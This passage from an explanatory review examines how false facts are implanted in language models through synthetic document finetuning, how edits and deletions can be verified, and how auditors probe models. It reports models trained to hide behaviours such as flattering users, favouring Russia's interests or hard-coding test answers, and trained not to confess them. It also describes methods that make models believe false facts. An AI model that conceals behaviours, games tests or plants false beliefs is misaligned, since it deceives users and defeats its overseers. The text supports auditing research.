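The third part of belief depth concerns the model's internal states. The team trained linear probes on 200 true and false statements about general knowledge, then applied them to statements about the implanted facts. After SDF, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompting had much the same effect on the probes, but prompted models abandoned the implanted facts under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

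In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts the model already knew. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some implanted facts were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic training data. These adversarial probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but with SDF they missed all five events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

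A model may believe an implanted claim even if a probe can distinguish it from the model's other beliefs. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the probes seem to have relied partly on whether a claim looked normal or surprising. If a linear probe finds no difference, that is also limited evidence of belief, since a more complex classifier might still find one.

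### Was AlphaEdit given a fair test?

AlphaEdit, like ROME, changes an association between a subject and an object. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole narratives, so they cut each description into single-sentence claims and had Claude rephrase these as edits. Many claims didn't fit this format well. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the state, year and subject makes the claim clear, but the extra words affect the internal state that AlphaEdit uses as its key, so the edit is tied partly to the wording.

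AlphaEdit's safeguard may also have lowered its score. The method restricts each change to directions that leave the layer's output unchanged for a large sample of existing facts. This protects unrelated knowledge, but an edit designed to disturb as little as possible is likely to do poorly on a test that rewards wide consequences.

The researchers generated many different rewrites of each claim for AlphaEdit, but using more of them brought no consistent improvement. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain AlphaEdit's poor results either. AlphaEdit selects the layer by causal tracing, and the earlier experiments on ROME suggest that many other layers would have worked about as well. The comparison is therefore good evidence that AlphaEdit is the wrong tool for implanting a detailed false narrative. It is weaker evidence about the simple edits AlphaEdit was built for, such as changing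 the city of one landmark, because the team didn't test SDF and AlphaEdit on those.

Much of SDF's advantage seems to come from its data. When the team replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the same description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. The size of the change to the weights mattered less. Add-on matrices of rank one, the same rank as a ROME edit, worked poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. Such matrices are usually added to many layers, whereas ROME changes only one. A useful next experiment would therefore train on the same documents but change only the layers that tracing identifies.

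SDF works without anyone first finding where the fact is stored, so changing a belief doesn't require localization. Facts may still have a location. Training adjusts whatever weights reduce the prediction error, and those may well include the MLP layers that ROME identified.

SDF also differs from persuading someone with good evidence, since attributing the claims to well-known institutions made no difference to how strongly the model believed them. Even a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and false weakened only the egregious beliefs. These results support Hase and colleagues' doubt that further training makes a model revise its beliefs rationally. They also show a risk in correcting a model this way, because the same process will install an error if the documents contain one.

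Most of this evidence also concerns planting falsehoods, whereas developers usually want to remove them. A true correction should fit better with the model's other knowledge, which might make it easier to implant than an egregious falsehood. But Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting falsehoods was easier than correcting mistaken beliefs, so a method that can plant a falsehood may not be able to correct one.

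### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

A deep change should affect related beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone. Linear probes on two smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, suggest that SDF only sometimes does this. After training on the false cake recipe, the 8-billion-weight model's average score for the target claims rose from 0.09 to 0.47, on a scale from false (0) to true (1), but scores for statements that those claims should have made more likely hardly changed. After training on the claim that mathematical results vary with location, scores for the consequences did shift in the expected direction. In the 3-billion-weight model, the changes spread more widely but also affected beliefs unrelated to the false fact.

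The training weakened the distinction between true and false statements more generally. In the larger model, the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the implanted fact. Training on a set of mathematical reasoning problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so narrow training of any kind may cause some of the damage. Each of these tests used only 20 to 40 statements.

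SDF can also make a model bring up its new fact unprompted. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained only on the synthetic documents would mention an implanted story about a drug approval when asked for career advice in health policy. Mixing in web text and starting each synthetic document with a special marker greatly reduced this, with little loss of belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or more unrelated text made the implanted topic less prominent in the model's internal states, but also affected how strongly the model held the false belief.

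### Can a prompt do the same job?

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a single training run enough. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, stating each fact in a marked part of the prompt before its document. They then used the same part of the prompt to state facts the model had never seen, and asked it questions about them.

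They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning, even in its reasoning, that the fact came from the prompt. By this measure, the original model believed the facts in only 9% of responses to simple questions, because when it went along with a false fact it nearly always cited the prompt. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. An ordinary prompt thus leads a model to comply much more often than to believe, but training can change how the model treats information in the prompt.

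The resulting beliefs were still shallower than those from SDF on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger found that the two methods performed similarly on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, except for events after the cutoff. The model abandoned the prompted beliefs more often when a user pushed back. But these beliefs did less damage elsewhere. The model kept most of its ability to tell real entities from invented ones, which SDF on a single fact largely destroyed.

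The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired responses, to stop the model from citing the prompt. This brought its scores level with ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model may have learned only not to mention the prompt. To check, they translated the model's internal states into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These were about as rare as when the model recalled true facts, which is some evidence of real belief, although the model may have represented doubt in some other way.

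## Verifying a correction or a deletion

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that it has edited a model to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, or that it has deleted a private person's phone number from the model. The evidence is usually a set of scores like ROME's, and the auditor needs to know how far the change extends beyond the tested prompt and its rewordings.

### How edit scores mislead

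Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, looked for prompts that make an edited model return to its old answer. They put one of three texts before the original prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?" They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the original prompt alone but the old answer when one of these texts comes first. Efficacy and paraphrase scores don't detect this because their prompts don't mention the old answer.

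The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer on facts from CounterFact. All four methods had 100% efficacy on these facts, and ROME and MEMIT scored at least 94% on paraphrases.

| Method | After a summary (%) | After repetition (%) | After a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

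The test set consists of hard cases, because the team kept only those in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted. The failure rates therefore don't apply to edits in general. The team didn't use AlphaEdit to select cases, yet AlphaEdit still did worst in two of the three columns.

The old answer appears in the added text, so a model might also repeat it by copying it from there. Xie and colleagues traced the reversions largely to attention heads in later layers, which bring the old answer to the end of the prompt. When they disabled the most prominent of these heads in the ROME-edited model, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. We would expect these changes whether the old fact survives outside the edited MLP layers or the heads merely copy from the added text. An auditor could distinguish these explanations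 by putting a different wrong answer, such as "Italian", in front of the prompt and checking whether the model repeats it as readily. In either case, a user who happens to mention French may undo the correction.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used tests that don't mention the old answer. They applied nine recent editing methods to two models, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. In the first test, they added "not" to the prompt. A model that has learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of plain prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. When the researchers made the edit with the negated sentence instead, the model still gave the ruled-out answer to 81.5% of plain prompts.

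This is less surprising given how these methods work. Like ROME, they change what the model computes at the subject's name, which comes before "is" or "is not" in these sentences. A GPT-style model computes each state only from the tokens so far, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same in both sentences, and the edit can't produce a different value for each. Later layers would have to account for the "not". Paraphrase scores can't reveal the problem, because a simple link between "Darrieux" and "English" is enough for a high score.

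Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a collapse on every dataset. On WikiCounterfact, one of the four datasets, the edited Llama models gave the new object for fewer than 9% of negated prompts after an ordinary edit. Some of the failures on the other datasets may come from general trouble with negation or from the damage that 2,000 edits do. Testing the unedited model on negated prompts about facts it already recalls correctly would show how much general trouble with negation contributes.

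In the second test, Liu and colleagues asked the edited model whether the new statement was true. This catches edits that work only when the expected answer is the new object itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT produced the new object for 93.4% of CounterFact prompts, but classified only 37.3% of the matching statements correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model either still held many of the old facts or tended to answer "false" in general.

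The right answer in this test was always "true", so a model that calls everything true would get a perfect score. This may have inflated the result for the editing method EMMET on the MQuAKE dataset, where the model produced the new object for only 38.2% of prompts but scored 74.1% on the true/false test. An auditor should therefore also ask the model whether the old statement and some unrelated false ones are true.

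*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests edited models by having them choose between the old and the new answer from memory, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. The paper uses the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model gives the new answer to an open question but doesn't choose it in this test. The test can thus show that a model still prefers the old answer when it sees both. Models edited with AlphaEdit and two newer methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, chose the new answer much less often than their ordinary scores suggested. RLEdit had made the new answer far more probable than the old one on the edit prompt, but this preference didn't carry over to the multiple-choice test. ROME's efficacy score compares these same two probabilities, so it would have counted these edits as successes.

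The same paper shows how much a score can depend on how evaluators compute it. Many use teacher forcing, feeding the model the correct beginning of the answer before it predicts each next token. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it. The unedited model scored 45.7% with it and 18.1% without, so an auditor who sees only an edited model's teacher-forced score can't tell how much of it came from the edit.

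### Does location help to erase knowledge?

Deletion has to meet a higher standard than correction. A correction may be good enough if the model reliably gives the new answer, but deletion means the model no longer stores the old one. Researchers have repeatedly recovered facts from models that appeared to have lost them.

One response is to change only the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments to test whether confining updates in this way contributes to unlearning. They concluded that the set of parameters that must change "is not strictly determined", which matches what Hase and colleagues found for editing. If many sets of weights will do, an auditor learns little from being told that a method changed the "right" ones.

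In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that whether an edit works depends on how researchers choose its location. Causal tracing selects components by their effect on the final answer. These components may only extract a fact and format it, so changing them could leave the fact intact in earlier layers, where the model can still reach it by another route. Guo and colleagues instead searched for the MLP layers that look the fact up and add it to the subject's representation.

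For facts about which sport an athlete plays, the researchers trained linear probes at every layer and picked the layers where accuracy rose steeply. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then picked the earlier MLPs that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For comparison, they also edited the whole model, as well as components selected by tracing or at random, with each selection matching the chosen layers in number of weights.

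When the team assigned new sports to 16 or 64 athletes, only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other localized edits by more than 40%. When the team then tried to restore the old facts, it recovered about 20% of the lost information after edits to the lookup layers and up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. Linear probes also found less of the old sport in the models with edited lookup layers, but this is weaker evidence because those layers were chosen using probes.

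The recovery result comes from this one task. In the other tasks, the old facts came back either too easily or hardly at all, whichever components the team had edited. When they changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, editing most locations worked about equally well.

The two papers are compatible on most points. Guo and colleagues found that edits guided by tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. Lee and colleagues' conclusion concerns which weights have to change, and some choices of weights could still remove more of the targeted knowledge than others. A location therefore matters to an auditor only if changes there pass tests that equally large changes elsewhere fail.

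Some newer results seem to favour localized unlearning but don't settle the question. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026), unlearning worked better on average when it updated a selected 75% of the layers than when it updated all of them. But 75% of the layers is hardly a specific location, and the averages combine three different rules for selecting layers. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) raises another problem. Researchers locate components before an update, but the update may change which components matter.

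### Location by design

Checking whether an unlearning method changes the right weights requires knowing which weights those are. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, and judging one localization method by another only shows whether the two agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing which weights would store the data before training the model on it.

One study continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. It divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. The unlearning methods then had to remove the details of people in three of the groups and keep those of people in the other three.

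The researchers scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the target groups shows more sign of the method's intervention than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while an "oracle", a simple method that was given the right weights to target, scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle. AlphaEdit was the least effective at forgetting.

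A model can pass an ordinary deletion test even if the deletion method changed its weights almost independently of where the data was stored. When Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the email addresses, the oracle's deletions were the most resistant. For numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO's deletions were equally resistant, so imprecise deletions are not always fragile. The random placement is also artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally.

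Developers could also use this idea to make later deletion easier. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved some MLP units and attention heads in every layer for knowledge they planned to remove. Text labelled as containing that knowledge could update only the reserved parts. When the model trained on text labelled as safe, they switched the reserved parts off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Unlabelled text could update everything. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

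Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. At equal performance on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles. Filters miss some relevant text, and a filtered model learns from whatever they miss. With this method, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still mostly updated the reserved parts, at least in smaller bilingual models.

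Restoring the lost biology knowledge took about seven times as much data as it did after RMU, an established method for unlearning in already trained models. This was about as much data as it took to teach biology to a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. Reaching the same general performance required about 6% more computation.

These models are still small, and the developer has to decide before training what to remove. The experiment also removed a broad subject, so it is weak evidence about deleting a single fact. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes where knowledge is stored from how much structure it shares with knowledge the model should keep. Biology overlaps with medicine no matter where in the model the developer puts it. But if the developer keeps a copy from before the deletion, an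 auditor can at least compare the model with and without the reserved parts, which no one can do for an ordinary model.

### What can an auditor conclude about belief?

A person who believes that Darrieux's mother tongue was English will usually say so, reject claims that contradict it and rely on it when it matters. We call this one belief because these tendencies normally go together. But the edited models could complete a sentence with "English" and then label that sentence false. It isn't obvious which response shows what the model believes, or that there is anything to find out beyond the responses themselves. On this view, language models have belief-like tendencies more than beliefs that are clearly present or absent.

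Role-play makes belief even harder to measure, because a model told to pretend that a claim is true can answer most direct questions as if it believed it. Even the harm-based test that Slocum and colleagues used relies on a pretending model dropping the pretence to avoid harm, and some models will write harmful things within a fiction.

People are inconsistent too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. An auditor can reasonably say that a model "believes" something if its answers, choices and plans agree across many tests. Otherwise, the auditor should report the tendencies separately.

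There is little sign so far that looking inside the model reliably avoids these problems. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools that read or change a model's internal states with tools that only question the model. They studied hidden behaviours, not facts. Each of their 56 models had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training had taught the models not to admit it. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run was a success if any guess was right.

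The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% without examining the target model's internals. Each used a helper model to write many varied prompts that took the target out of its usual way of answering, for example by having it write the user's next message.

Internal tools helped only with some models. For models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and had weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models trained on example conversations. When models had stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

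Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of its clues. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal states into more readable features, picked out features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of such clues.

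An auditor checking a known edit also has an easier task than the agent had, because the auditor already has the hypothesis, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that thinking of the right hypothesis was harder than checking it. AuditBench is therefore a good reason not to rely on internal tools alone, but it is weaker evidence of how well they can confirm a particular correction. The average success rate across tools also varied by type of model, from 51.3% for the easiest group, which came from synthetic documents, to 22.2% for the hardest. An auditor who tests a tool only on models made with SDF may therefore trust it too much.

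### A procedure for auditors

1. State the claim. Specify the fact, whether the developer claims a new answer, a new belief or a deletion, and which results would count against the claim. "The model says 'English' when a prompt names Darrieux" requires much less evidence than "the model no longer holds the old fact".
2. Choose tests that the edit was not optimized for. For a correction, these could include negated prompts, true/false questions about both the old and the new statement, descriptions that don't name the subject, and prompts that mention the old answer. Run them on the unedited model as well, and on the unedited model with an instruction to pretend.
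3. Compare with control locations. If the claim depends on where the developer changed the model, repeat the tests after comparable changes at random places. If those changes do as well, remove the location from the claim.
4. Report what remains untested, such as other languages, longer conversations, consequences of the fact that nobody checked, and attempts at recovery that nobody made. Word the result to match, for example "no sign of the old answer in these 400 prompts" instead of "forgotten".
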